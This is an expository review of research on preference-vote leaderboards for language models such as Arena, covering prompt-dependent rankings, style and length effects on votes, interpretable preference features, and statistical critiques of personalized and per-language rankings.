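P2L ranks all 130 models for any prompt, even when it has little evidence. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) uses a simpler model for which margins of error can be calculated. It gives each language model a base score, plus a fixed adjustment for each of ten labels that a prompt may carry, such as "code" or "creativity". The paper fits this model to votes on ten language models, taken from an Arena dataset of about 140,000 comparisons.

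They then calculated a 95% range for each model's rank on prompts with only one label, for 100 ranges in total. Only two narrowed to a single rank: first place for Grok-4 on prompts with specific requirements, and last place for Amazon's Nova Pro on creativity. Many others were very wide. Qwen-Max, for instance, ranked sixth for creative writing, with a range from 1 to 10.

Real prompts usually have several labels, and some combinations gave clearer results. For a typical complex programming prompt, Qwen-Max ranked second, with a 95% range of 1 to 3, and Grok-4 ranked last, with a range that included only last place. For a typical creative prompt, Grok-4 ranked first, with a range that included only first place, and Qwen-Max ranked ninth, with a range of 4 to 10. The order of two models can therefore reverse from one kind of prompt to another, even though most individual ranks remain uncertain.

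In an older set of about 55,000 votes, Avelar Menendez and colleagues let the scores of five models change steadily with the length of the prompt. For prompts of 14 to 88 tokens (words or parts of words), GPT-4-1106 was clearly first and Vicuna-7b clearly last. Beyond 1,127 tokens, every model's rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 5. The votes couldn't separate the models on these long prompts, though the models may still differ in quality. P2L is far more flexible than their method and may make better forecasts, but its scores for an unusual prompt deserve the same caution, however exact they look.

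### New models and better-chosen votes

P2L has one output for each model in its training data, so it can't rank a model released later until people have voted on it and someone has retrained the network. Arena retrains Max periodically for the same reason.

*Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering* (Wu, Silwal and Zhang, 2026) reduces the number of comparisons needed to score a new model. The method sorts prompts into clusters, usually 30, by the similarity of their text and by which models did well on them. A prompt can belong partly to several clusters. The method then fits a set of Bradley–Terry scores in each cluster. To add a new model, it keeps the clusters and estimates only that model's score in each.

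For a new prompt, the method can also use the result of one comparison between two models' answers to choose the best-fitting clusters. The table shows the reduction in log loss, relative to a pooled ranking, on three sets of test questions.

| Collection | Clusters from text only, no extra comparison | Wu and colleagues' clusters, no extra comparison | Clusters from text only, one comparison | Wu and colleagues' clusters, one comparison |
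|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPROUT | 10.5% | 11.6% | 14.0% | 26.2% |
| RouterBench | 6.8% | 8.3% | 8.4% | 31.1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.7% | 1.3% | 1.8% | 21.0% |

Without the extra comparison, the new clusters improved the result by only about one percentage point. With it, they did far better, and a router based on them chose better answers than P2L on SPROUT. But P2L had only the prompt, so the test favored the router. The comparisons also came from a single judge's scores for each answer, so they contained no differences between voters. One such comparison can reveal a good deal about a question, but one person's vote on Arena would reveal less because it also reflects noise and personal taste.

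The choice of models to compare could also depend on the prompt. Chiang and colleagues' rule, described earlier, favours pairs whose overall result is uncertain. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (Roy, Ren and Yu, 2026) estimates the uncertainty separately for each prompt. If the order of A and B is already clear for programming but not for poetry, the method shows that pair more often on poetry prompts. It also corrects the final choice of model when preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula. On three sets of language-model comparisons, it needed fewer votes to identify the best model for each prompt than choosing pairs at random did.

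## What votes reward: readable descriptions of preference

P2L can predict which model will win on a question about SQL, but its scores don't show why. The winner's answers may be more accurate, or only longer. Researchers have looked for statements that a person can read and test against the votes, such as "voters prefer longer answers". Some measure features they already suspect of influencing votes. Others use an algorithm to discover the features, or ask a language model to write the principles voters seem to follow.

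### Length, formatting and tone

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a version of the Arena ranking with "style control". Style control adds to the Bradley–Terry fit the differences between the two answers in length and in their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages:

logit of A's chance = A's score − B's score + 0.249 × (difference in length) + smaller terms for formatting

The relative difference in length is A's length minus B's, divided by their sum. By this measure, lengths of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02, while lengths of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. The researchers then rescaled the differences so that one unit equals one standard deviation.

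A coefficient of 0.249 means one unit of extra length multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.249, or 1.28. If two models are equally strong, an answer that is one unit longer wins 56% of the votes, as if its model were 43 Elo points better. If the standard deviation were 0.3, for example, one unit would correspond to an answer nearly twice as long as the other. A 40-token answer would then win 57% of votes against a 20-token one, but a 520-token answer would win only 50.4% against a 500-token one.

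The table gives the coefficients from three fits, with the win rate that each implies for one extra unit.

| Features in the fit | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 (56%) | 0.031 (51%) | 0.024 (51%) | 0.019 (50%) |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 (53%) | 0.044 (51%) | 0.056 (51%) |
| Length only | 0.267 (57%) | – | – | – |

When the fit includes all four features, formatting hardly matters. When it omits length, the coefficient for lists more than triples, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the fit attributes part of the effect of length to them. The size of a coefficient therefore depends on which other features are in the fit.

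The adjustment lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Arena has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025 (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *RSI Arena*).

The fit can separate a model's strength from the effect of its wordiness only because the length gap varies between battles. If A's answers were always exactly one unit longer than B's, a strong A with no length effect would fit their votes as well as a weaker A with a large length effect. The estimate of the length effect therefore comes mostly from comparing battles between the same two models, some where A's answer was much longer and some where it wasn't.

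In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji counts and tone to the analysis. A language model classified each chatbot's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers won 64% of votes against neutral ones, but that raw figure includes the effects of every other difference between the answers and the models that wrote them. When the fit also included length and formatting, the coefficient for a very positive tone was only 0.029. It rose to 0.042 without those controls, so very positive answers also tend to differ in length or formatting.

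Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that some users had asked for insults, with prompts such as "Roast me". A single coefficient for tone averages these prompts with others where an insult would be a bad answer.

### Citations in answers that use web search

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the same method in *Search Arena* to study chatbots that search the web. They collected 12,652 votes on 13 models in seven weeks and added features of the citations to the Bradley–Terry fit.

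| Feature of the answer | Coefficient | Win rate with one extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Length, on factual questions only | 0.156 | 54% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations of technology sites | 0.073 | 52% |
| Citations of Wikipedia | −0.071 | 48% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 | 57% |

Length mattered less than half as much when people wanted a fact. The coefficient for Wikipedia was negative. Judging from the rejected answers, this may be because some Wikipedia articles were too broad for the question and others were out of date, not necessarily because voters distrust Wikipedia. In one battle over sports news, the losing answer cited Wikipedia and the winner cited a news outlet with more recent information.

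For the last two rows, a language model read the cited pages in about 800 conversations and judged whether they supported the claims. Irrelevant citations had almost the same coefficient as supporting ones. Miroyan and colleagues worry that voters are impressed by citations without checking them, which is plausible because checking takes time. But with 800 votes, each coefficient would have a 95% margin of error of at least 0.14, so the true coefficient for irrelevant citations could be only half that for supporting ones. Voters may also like answers with many irrelevant citations because those answers may cover more material.

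### Discovering features automatically

These studies could test only features that someone had thought to measure. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead discovered features with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses data and then reconstructs it. They turned each answer into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. The result represents how the two answers differ, but its individual numbers have no clear meaning.

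The autoencoder converts the 1,536 numbers into 32 features, then uses them to approximate the original numbers. On average, only four features can be nonzero per pair. With so few, the approximation is most accurate when each feature represents a difference that recurs in many pairs, such as bullet points versus paragraphs. That feature is positive if the first answer has more bullet points and negative if the second does.

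The autoencoder doesn't need the votes, so researchers can use it to check what a dataset can measure before they pay anyone to vote. If both answers in every pair use bullet points, no number of votes will show whether people like them.

To describe each feature, the researchers gave GPT-5 five pairs with high values of the feature and asked what distinguished the answers. They repeated this with other examples to get five candidate descriptions. To test each candidate, they had GPT-5 mini judge which answer fitted it better in each of 300 other pairs. They kept the candidate whose judgements correlated best with the feature's values, and dropped the feature if even that correlation was not statistically significant.

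About 20 of the 32 features passed in a typical dataset, but the test is lenient. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. The average was 0.33, and a correlation of that size means the description accounts for about 11% of the variation in its feature. The descriptions may fit somewhat better than this, because GPT-5 mini's answers were limited to "first", "second" or "neither". Still, "refuses user's request" is a rough label, and some pairs with a high value for that feature may contain no refusal.

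Movva and colleagues also asked three outside researchers to rate 47 features that predicted votes. The researchers found all 47 understandable and 41 helpful. These ratings show that the descriptions are clear, but not that they are correct. For a stronger check, the team compared the features with voters' written explanations. For 60% of 5,000 votes, at least one of the pair's active features matched the voter's stated reason, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The comparison ignored whether the voter liked or disliked the feature, so it tests only whether the feature was relevant to the vote.

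### How much a few features predict

Movva and colleagues measured predictive power by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a model gives A a higher chance of winning in a randomly chosen vote that A won than in one that A lost. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect forecasts score 1. They compared the 32 features with a reward model, which reads the full text of the prompt and answers.

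| Dataset | Reward model | 32 features | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |

The features kept 67% of the reward model's gain on average. They kept 93% on Arena, but this is less impressive because the reward model itself predicted those votes poorly. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and programming. Accuracy would probably matter more on those questions, and embeddings are unlikely to capture it.

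HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants, is much harder to summarise. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models to predict its votes, and none reached an AUC of 0.74 from the text alone. Adding four measurements (length, refusal, toxicity and the answer's similarity to the prompt) raised the best result to 0.84. Each measurement had a weak effect alone, but combinations mattered. For instance, people may want a refusal when a request is dangerous and dislike one when it is harmless, but a list of separate statements averages the two cases.

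### Different datasets reward different things

Movva and colleagues estimated how each feature changed an answer's chance of winning when the two answers were equally long. The figures below compare having more of the feature with having less. A change of −31 points means the answer with more of the feature wins roughly 35% of the votes and its opponent wins 65%.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
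|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 points |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 points |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Uses paragraphs, not lists | −48 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
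| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 points |

Each dataset had its own autoencoder, so the researchers also had GPT-5 mini apply the same 12 descriptions to 10,000 pairs from every dataset. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred in Arena and Reddit but less likely in HH-RLHF. Arena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, but in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of any feature.

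Noise can't explain such reversals across thousands of votes. But the datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their voters. PRISM encouraged people to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, and someone who enjoys a joke on Reddit may not want one in that kind of discussion. How researchers generate the answers also matters. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instructions, but PRISM took answers from 21 language models, while Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with "diverse values". PRISM's answers differed mainly in tone and in whether they addressed the question, and Community Alignment's differed more in content.

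An average can also hide differences between voters within one dataset. On average, Community Alignment's voters strongly favour lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs.

Researchers can use the descriptions to find votes that a developer wouldn't want to train on. On Arena, the strongest examples of the refusal feature were battles in which one model declined a harmful or sexual request and the other complied, and voters usually chose the one that complied. A reward model trained on Arena votes chose the safe answer only 8.9% of the time on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. Reversing the votes in the 1,000 strongest examples raised the score to 46.2% and left performance on other tests about the same.

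### Writing votes down as principles

In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge answers. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this process by deriving written principles directly from votes, without numerical features.

Their method shows a language model one pair of answers with its winner and asks for rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". After doing this for many pairs, it groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each rule to all the pairs, choosing an answer or marking the rule as irrelevant. The method ranks the rules by correct choices minus incorrect ones, and the best become the constitution. Another language model can then use the constitution to predict new votes.

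Findeis and colleagues tested this on 648 comparisons from AlpacaEval, each judged by four people. GPT-4o with a constitution predicted the majority's choices about as well as GPT-4o with a simple instruction to pick the better answer. That result can't show whether the principles contributed anything, because GPT-4o could already predict what people tend to like without them.

The researchers therefore reversed all the votes, so that the worse answer counted as the winner. They derived a constitution from half the comparisons and tested it on the other half. GPT-4o agreed with 34% of the reversed votes without the constitution and 61% with it. With 324 test comparisons, the margin of error on each figure is about 5 points, so the principles clearly conveyed what the votes rewarded.

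In a smaller test, GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance at predicting reversed votes from constitutions that GPT-4o had written for them. The same constitution can therefore predict votes when one language model uses it and fail when another does. Findeis and colleagues also point out that different constitutions can fit the same votes, so a good fit doesn't prove that voters followed those rules.

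Movva and colleagues later compared the two approaches, using the top ten features from each method on five datasets. Of their own 50 features, 43 had a statistically significant effect on votes, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be general, such as answering the question with specifics, and did not capture Arena voters' dislike of refusals. When they fitted both sets together, 34 of the features and 21 of the principles remained significant, so each method had found something the other had not.

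### Descriptions that people can correct

When two options differ in many ways, a choice between them doesn't reveal the reason for it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted small classes, not a name that comes earlier in the alphabet. A standard Bradley–Terry model fitted to embeddings lacks prior knowledge about which reasons are plausible, so it treats every difference as a possible reason.

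Their method uses a language model to generate reasons for choosing each option, then condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named scales, such as "emotional depth" for films. The language model compares options on each scale, and the system finds the direction in the embeddings that best matches those comparisons. When a person chooses a film, the system can show what it has inferred, such as that the person loves emotional films. The person can remove or change that statement, and the system combines the correction with the choices.

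In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, models restricted to these scales predicted later choices better than models restricted to random directions. Corrections improved the predictions further. People also preferred the resulting profiles of their tastes, although this is weaker evidence than accurate predictions.

The method may work less well for chatbot answers. Its scales captured 14% to 17% of the variation between options for dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% for chatbot answers. That 6% could still include most of what people care about, but the two experiments didn't test this for chatbot answers.

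Researchers can also correct a reward model directly. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features. Changing a feature's weight changes the scores of all answers in which that feature is active, and only those. This shows how the model calculates a score, but not what the feature means. GPT-4o described one feature as covering scientific calculations, programming and "narrative elements with a technical or structured theme", which could fit many answers.

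### Do voters like length, or what long answers contain?

Each coefficient above is a correlation. LMSYS warns that something it didn't measure, such as a step-by-step explanation of a difficult problem, may make an answer both longer and better. Voters who care only about the explanation would still produce a positive coefficient for length.

Community Alignment's voters tended to reject answers that mentioned sustainability. Movva and colleagues read the answers and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. When one user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, for example, the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand. Voters probably disliked the irrelevance rather than environmentalism in general, since three quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. But a reward model could learn to penalise any mention of the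 environment.

Features can also be more common in the answers of particular models. Movva and colleagues found that headings, lists and bold text raised the win rate on Arena by 19 points. In style control, one extra unit of all three together would raise the win rate in an even contest only from 50% to 52%. The two analyses differ in their prompts and dates, and also in what they adjust for. Style control gives every model its own score, while Movva and colleagues adjusted only for length. If strong models format their answers more heavily, the 19-point estimate includes some of the effect of those models' other strengths.

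*RSI Arena* provides some evidence from chatbots whose answers changed between two rounds of voting. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same starting model, and visitors voted between pairs of answers. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes, but the length coefficient was 0.17, with a 95% interval that included zero. Lists had a coefficient of 0.29. The agents then retrained their chatbots using the votes, and visitors voted again. The median answer length of the chatbot with the shortest answers rose from 61 tokens to 508, and its gap to a fixed reference model shrank from 207 Elo points to 35.

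Huang and colleagues had already adjusted both ratings for length and formatting, so the adjusted gap should have changed little if length alone had been responsible. The longer answers probably contained more of what voters wanted, although a straight-line adjustment may be too small for very short answers. Another chatbot gained 98 points with almost no change in length, but the margin of error on such a change is roughly 100 points with 150 to 200 votes per model. Retraining also changed much more than length, so these results can't isolate the effect of length.

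An experiment could separate the effect of length on votes from the effect of content. Researchers would take an existing answer and prepare two versions twice as long, one padded with repetition and the other expanded with useful detail. Each voter would compare one of the three versions, chosen at random, with the same competing answer. The table shows possible results if voters cared only about length or only about content.

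| Version | Win rate if voters like length | Win rate if voters like the added content |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 50% |
| Padded to twice the length | 56% | 50% |
| Expanded with useful detail | 56% | 56% |

If long answers on Arena usually contain more detail, ordinary votes would give length a positive coefficient whether voters prefer length itself or the added detail. Only votes on the padded version can distinguish the two. About 2,100 votes on each version would reduce the 95% margin of error on the difference between two versions to 3 percentage points. The researchers would also need independent readers to confirm that the padding added nothing useful.

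LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Wu and Aji took a related approach in *Style Over Substance*, asking people to judge answers with deliberate flaws, including factual errors. Findeis and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people sometimes prefer correct grammar to true statements. Because researchers choose the flaws, such a study gives stronger evidence of what causes a preference than a coefficient estimated from ordinary votes.

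On the leaderboard, style control takes about 43 Elo points from a model whose answers are one unit longer than its opponents'. This removes a bias if voters reward length for its own sake, but it penalizes the model for giving people useful information if they reward the extra content.

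## Rankings for single users and single languages: real differences or too few votes?

Style control changes the order of the models, but it still gives everyone the same ranking. Two studies from 2026 fitted separate rankings for individual users and for individual languages. Both found that these differed greatly from the pooled ranking and concluded that the pooled ranking misleads people. But a ranking fitted to a few dozen votes would differ from the pooled one even if every voter had identical preferences. The differences are evidence of varied preferences only if they are larger than small samples alone would produce.

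### Rankings for 115 users

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) used about 33,000 Arena votes from April to June 2023. Of the 13,383 users, 115 voted in at least 25 battles. These 115 sent an average of 59 different prompts each, ranging from 25 to 380. According to LMSYS's *chatbot_arena_conversations*, the data came from about 13,000 IP addresses, so some "users" may be several people sharing a connection.

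The researchers ranked up to 20 models for each user in two ways. One was an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to the user's votes. The other was the original Elo rule from chess, which updates the ratings after every vote. Each model starts at 1,000, and the winner takes points from the loser:

points gained = 32 × (1 − the winner's expected chance of winning)

A win between two equally rated models is worth 16 points, and a win by a strong favourite is worth less.

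They then measured the rank correlation between each user's ranking and the pooled one, using only the models that user had judged. The correlation is 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

| | Elo rule | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with the pooled ranking | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| 95% interval for the average | 0.39 to 0.48 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Range across users | −0.32 to 0.90 | −0.55 to 0.75 |
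| Users with a correlation below 0.5 | 80 of 115 | 108 of 115 |

Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that many users have fundamentally different preferences, and that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

### How much agreement to expect from 59 votes

The following rough estimate shows what correlation to expect if all users shared the pooled ranking exactly and differed only by chance.

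Each of a user's 59 votes compares two of the 20 models, so each model appears in about six votes. A vote provides the most information about a model's score when the two models are evenly matched. If the first model's chance of winning is p, the vote adds p(1 − p) to the information, and the standard error of the score is 1 divided by the square root of the total. For typical pairs in this dataset, p(1 − p) averages about 0.21, so a score based on six votes has a standard error of about 0.9 logits.

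The real differences between the models were smaller than that. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) lists ratings for 20 models from the same spring, from 826 for LLaMA-13B to 1,227 for GPT-4. Their standard deviation is 110 points, or 0.63 logits. This gives:

expected correlation = 0.63 / √(0.63² + 0.9²) ≈ 0.58

| Votes by one user | Battles per model | Standard error of a score, in logits | Expected correlation with the pooled ranking |
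|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.42 |
| 59 | 5.9 | 0.9 | 0.58 |
| 380 | 38 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.22 | 0.95 |

A few very active users raise the average vote count, so most of the 115 probably cast fewer than 59 votes. It is reasonable to expect a correlation of 0.4 to 0.6 for the group. This estimate assumes that votes are independent and that each model appears equally often. It also uses an error formula meant for larger samples, and an ordinary correlation in place of a rank correlation. Even so, the average correlation of 0.43 under the Elo rule could arise without any differences in taste.

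An average correlation of 0.43 is also compatible with large differences in taste. Suppose each user's taste moves every model's score up or down by a random amount. With the error of a 59-vote user, the correlation would fall to 0.43 if these personal shifts had a standard deviation of about 1 logit, more than the 0.63-logit spread that users share. With the error of a 25-vote user, the error alone would account for the 0.43, without any personal shifts. Researchers can therefore learn little from the average correlation about how much tastes vary until they measure the sampling error directly.

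Results for single users are even less certain. The correlation between two unrelated orderings of 20 models varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.23. Users' correlations with the pooled ranking had a standard deviation of 0.26 under the Elo rule and 0.28 under Bradley–Terry, so chance could explain most of the variation between users. A user whose measured correlation is −0.1 may well agree with the pooled ranking. Gârbacea and colleagues found a statistically significant Bradley–Terry correlation for only 9.6% of users and took this as a sign that the other users' rankings were unrelated to the pooled one. But with so few votes, the test would often miss real agreement.

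### Why two fits to the same votes disagree

The average Bradley–Terry correlation of 0.04 is too low for this explanation, because identical users should have produced a correlation near 0.5. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry detects individual preferences that the Elo rule smooths towards the crowd's average.

But the Elo rule can't smooth a user's ranking towards the crowd's, because it uses only that user's votes and starts every model at 1,000. Any smoothing brings the models' scores closer together and doesn't put GPT-4 ahead of LLaMA-13B. The resulting rankings have a correlation of 0.43 with the pooled ranking, so the agreement must come from the users' own votes. The Bradley–Terry fits used the same votes but, for unclear reasons, didn't recover this agreement.

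Sparse data can explain part of the loss. Suppose a user votes for model X the one time they see it, and for model Y five of the six times they see it. Bradley–Terry puts X above Y, because a model that has never lost gets an infinite score. Under the Elo rule, X rises to 1,016 and Y to about 1,055, so Y leads. The Elo rule works like shrinkage here, since a model with few votes can't move far from its starting score.

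Such cases would be common. If 31% of votes were ties, as in the later Arena data that Xing analysed, 59 votes among 20 models would leave about four decisive battles per model. An evenly matched model wins all four or loses all four one time in eight. There is about a 93% chance that at least one of the 20 models does so, and the Bradley–Terry fit then has no finite solution. The order of several undefeated models may depend on when the software stops searching.

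A model that won all its battles is more likely to be good than bad, so even these extreme scores should have weakened the correlation with the pooled ranking without removing it. A fault in the calculation is therefore a more likely explanation for the correlation of 0.04 than hidden preferences. The researchers used code that Arena had published for its own, much larger dataset, and that code may not handle missing pairs and infinite scores well.

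### What users ask and how they write

Gârbacea and colleagues also used a topic model to find ten topics across all users' prompts, then described each user by the average mix of topics in their prompts. In a more detailed analysis, one user's prompts covered only four topics, mainly history and government, while another's covered more than 20.

The researchers scored the writing style of each prompt on 768 features, such as bluntness, correct capitalisation and missing articles. Users fell into three clusters: those who wrote in a formal, structured way, those who wrote in informal fragments, and those in between. A further analysis produced six styles, which language models labelled theatrical, academic, fervent, hostile, inquisitive and fragmented.

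These differences are better established than the differences in rankings, because a single prompt contains far more information than a vote. But they are differences in what people ask and how they ask it, not in which answers they prefer.

The researchers then tested whether the profiles could predict a user's ranking. They trained neural networks on 97 users to predict each user's scores for the 20 models from 778 numbers about that user, and measured the error on the other 18 users. For comparison, they predicted for everyone the average score of the training users.

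| Scores to predict | Error when predicting the average | Error with topic and style | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rule | 0.688 | 0.450 | 35% |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.510 | 0.450 | 12% |

The errors are measured in standard deviations of the scores. The reductions are probably overstated, because the researchers tried many network designs and chose those with the lowest error on the same 18 users. A fair test would use a third group of users who played no part in that choice.

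The comparison also makes the average easy to beat, because the researchers measured absolute error, for which the best constant guess is the median, not the mean. Under the Elo rule, a model keeps its rating of 1,000 for any user who never voted on it. Suppose 60 of 100 users never voted on some model, and its rating is 1,050 for the other 40. Predicting the mean of 1,020 for everyone gives an average error of 24 points, while predicting 1,000 gives 20. A network could learn to predict 1,000 and reduce the error by 17% without using any information about individual users. If the 20 scores included models that users had never voted on, this may account for some of the 35%.

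Predicting fitted scores is also an indirect test, since each score contains a large random error. Predicting votes avoids this error. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on 89 users from the same 2023 Arena data in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. They selected votes on which five AI judges disagreed, because personal taste was more likely to matter there. For each user, a language model used some of the votes to write a short description of the person's preferences and pick out informative examples. The researchers then tried to predict the user's other votes.

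| Method, using the largest language model tested | Without the user's history | With the user's history |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge with no training on Arena votes | 56.7% | 62.0% |
| Reward model trained on pooled votes | 71.5% | 72.2% |

The reward model gained less than one percentage point, well within its margin of error of about five points. The untrained judge gained more, and its accuracy rose by about 0.8 points with each additional vote it received. But the examples may have helped it predict what Arena voters like in general, which the reward model could already do. The researchers could test this by giving the judge another user's votes and seeing whether it improves as much.

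Ryan and colleagues made a similar comparison in PRISM, whose users had also stated what they wanted from a chatbot. A language model found a strong match between a person's statement and the description inferred from that person's votes 56% of the time, compared with 46% to 47% for a randomly chosen person's statement. Votes therefore contain some information about individual tastes, although this information barely improved the best predictions.

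### Splitting each user's votes in half

Researchers could use the existing votes to test whether the 115 users have different preferences. They would randomly split each user's votes into two halves and fit a ranking to each half, with shrinkage. They would then check whether two rankings from the same user agree more than rankings from different users do.

If tastes differ, two halves of one user's votes agree better than halves from different users, because the same taste affects both. There is no such gap if everyone shares one ranking. The table shows the expected correlations for users with 59 votes, under the same assumptions as before.

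| | Two halves from the same user | Halves from two different users |
|---|---|---|
| No differences in taste | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Tastes vary as much as the models' average scores | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Because all these correlations are low, comparisons between a single user's ranking and the pooled one are hard to interpret. The gap between the columns is the useful measure, because both columns contain the same sampling error. With 115 users, chance would typically move the same-user average by only about 0.02, so a gap of 0.16 would be easy to detect.

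A gap would show that users have lasting differences, but these might not be in taste. Someone who asks only about programming will keep favouring models that program well. To isolate taste, researchers would have to compare users who ask about the same subjects. They should also check whether the two halves of a user's votes agree only because one long conversation contributed votes to both.

### Rankings for 116 languages

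*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) uses 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties on 52 models, from data that LMArena (2025) released. The prompts were in 116 languages. The researchers fitted one ranking to all the votes and 388 others to groups of at least 50 votes. They defined the groups by language, language family, ten types of task (such as coding and creative writing), and combinations of language and task.

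They report that 72% of the decisive votes cancel out, and that the pooled ranking gave the actual winner a chance of at least 70% in only about a tenth of votes. Within languages, the scores were much further apart and the forecasts more confident. Grok-4 ranked third overall but last of 52 for Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hausa. The researchers conclude that the apparent noise in the pooled data is "a mixture of coherent but conflicting subpopulations". They propose replacing the single ranking with a small set, and found five rankings that together "cover" 96% of votes.

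When every voter has the same 64% chance of choosing the better model, 72% of votes also cancel, so the cancellation is not evidence of conflicting groups.

The study also makes the models look closer than they are. On its Elo scale, a 400-point lead means a 91% chance of winning, but the conversion table in its appendix gives 73% because it uses powers of e instead of powers of 10. This error affects one of the main claims, that the top 50 models on Arena's website were statistically indistinguishable. Moondra and colleagues base this claim on the models being within 50 points of one another, which they say gives the first only a 53% chance of beating the fiftieth. The correct figure is 57%, and a few hundred votes between two such models would be enough to distinguish them.

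In the study's pooled ranking, the first model leads the fiftieth by 268 points and should beat it 82% of the time. Under the appendix's conversion, no model could have more than a 67% chance of beating any other. That would contradict the finding that, under the pooled ranking, some winners had at least a 70% chance of winning.

### Fifty votes for 52 models

Moondra and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in each group, and treated a wide gap as a sign that the group's voters agreed. A wide gap can also result from having very few votes. Fifty votes are too few to connect 52 models into one network, which takes at least 51. Many models will also have won all their battles or lost them all, so their scores have no finite value. The next table gives estimates of how many, assuming that the models are evenly matched and meet at random.

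| Votes in the group | Average battles per model | Models that only won or only lost, out of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.9 | about 25 |
| 100 | 3.8 | about 13 |
| 200 | 7.7 | about 2 |
| 500 | 19 | almost none |

The voters in this example have no preferences, yet the smaller groups would still show enormous gaps. The gaps in the study are also too large to describe real preferences. Moondra and colleagues report that grouping by language increased them about a hundredfold. The gap in the pooled ranking was 277 points, so the increase would bring it to about 27,700. A lead that large would mean odds of about 10⁶⁹ to 1, which no group of voters could establish.

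Some of the rankings depend on little evidence. In one example from the study, voters judging creative writing in Italian preferred Llama 4 Maverick to GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 to an experimental version of Amazon's Nova. Nobody compared a model from one pair with a model from the other. The fit still ranked all four, in the order Llama, o3, Nova, GPT-4.1 mini.

As a check, the researchers fitted rankings to random groups of votes and to votes from single hours. The gaps were much narrower in these groups than in the language groups. This would be good evidence of real differences between languages if the random groups were as small as the language groups, but the researchers don't report how large the random groups were. A random group of 5,000 votes would have a narrower gap than a language group of 50 even if language had no effect on the votes.

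The results for tasks also suggest that group size matters. Every prompt had at least one of the ten task labels, so task groups averaged more than 10,000 votes. The 116 languages averaged fewer than 800 decisive votes each, and English accounted for a large share of them. Rankings by task looked much like the pooled ranking, while rankings by language had wide gaps. Moondra and colleagues took this as a sign that language matters more than task, but the difference in group size would produce the same pattern.

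### How five rankings can cover almost every vote

A ranking covers a vote if it gives the winner at least a chosen probability, such as 65%. The researchers checked each group's ranking on the same votes used to fit it. A model that won its only battle in a group gets a very high score, so the ranking predicts that win with near certainty. This correct prediction shows that the ranking matches the votes it was fitted to, but not that it would predict another vote from the same group.

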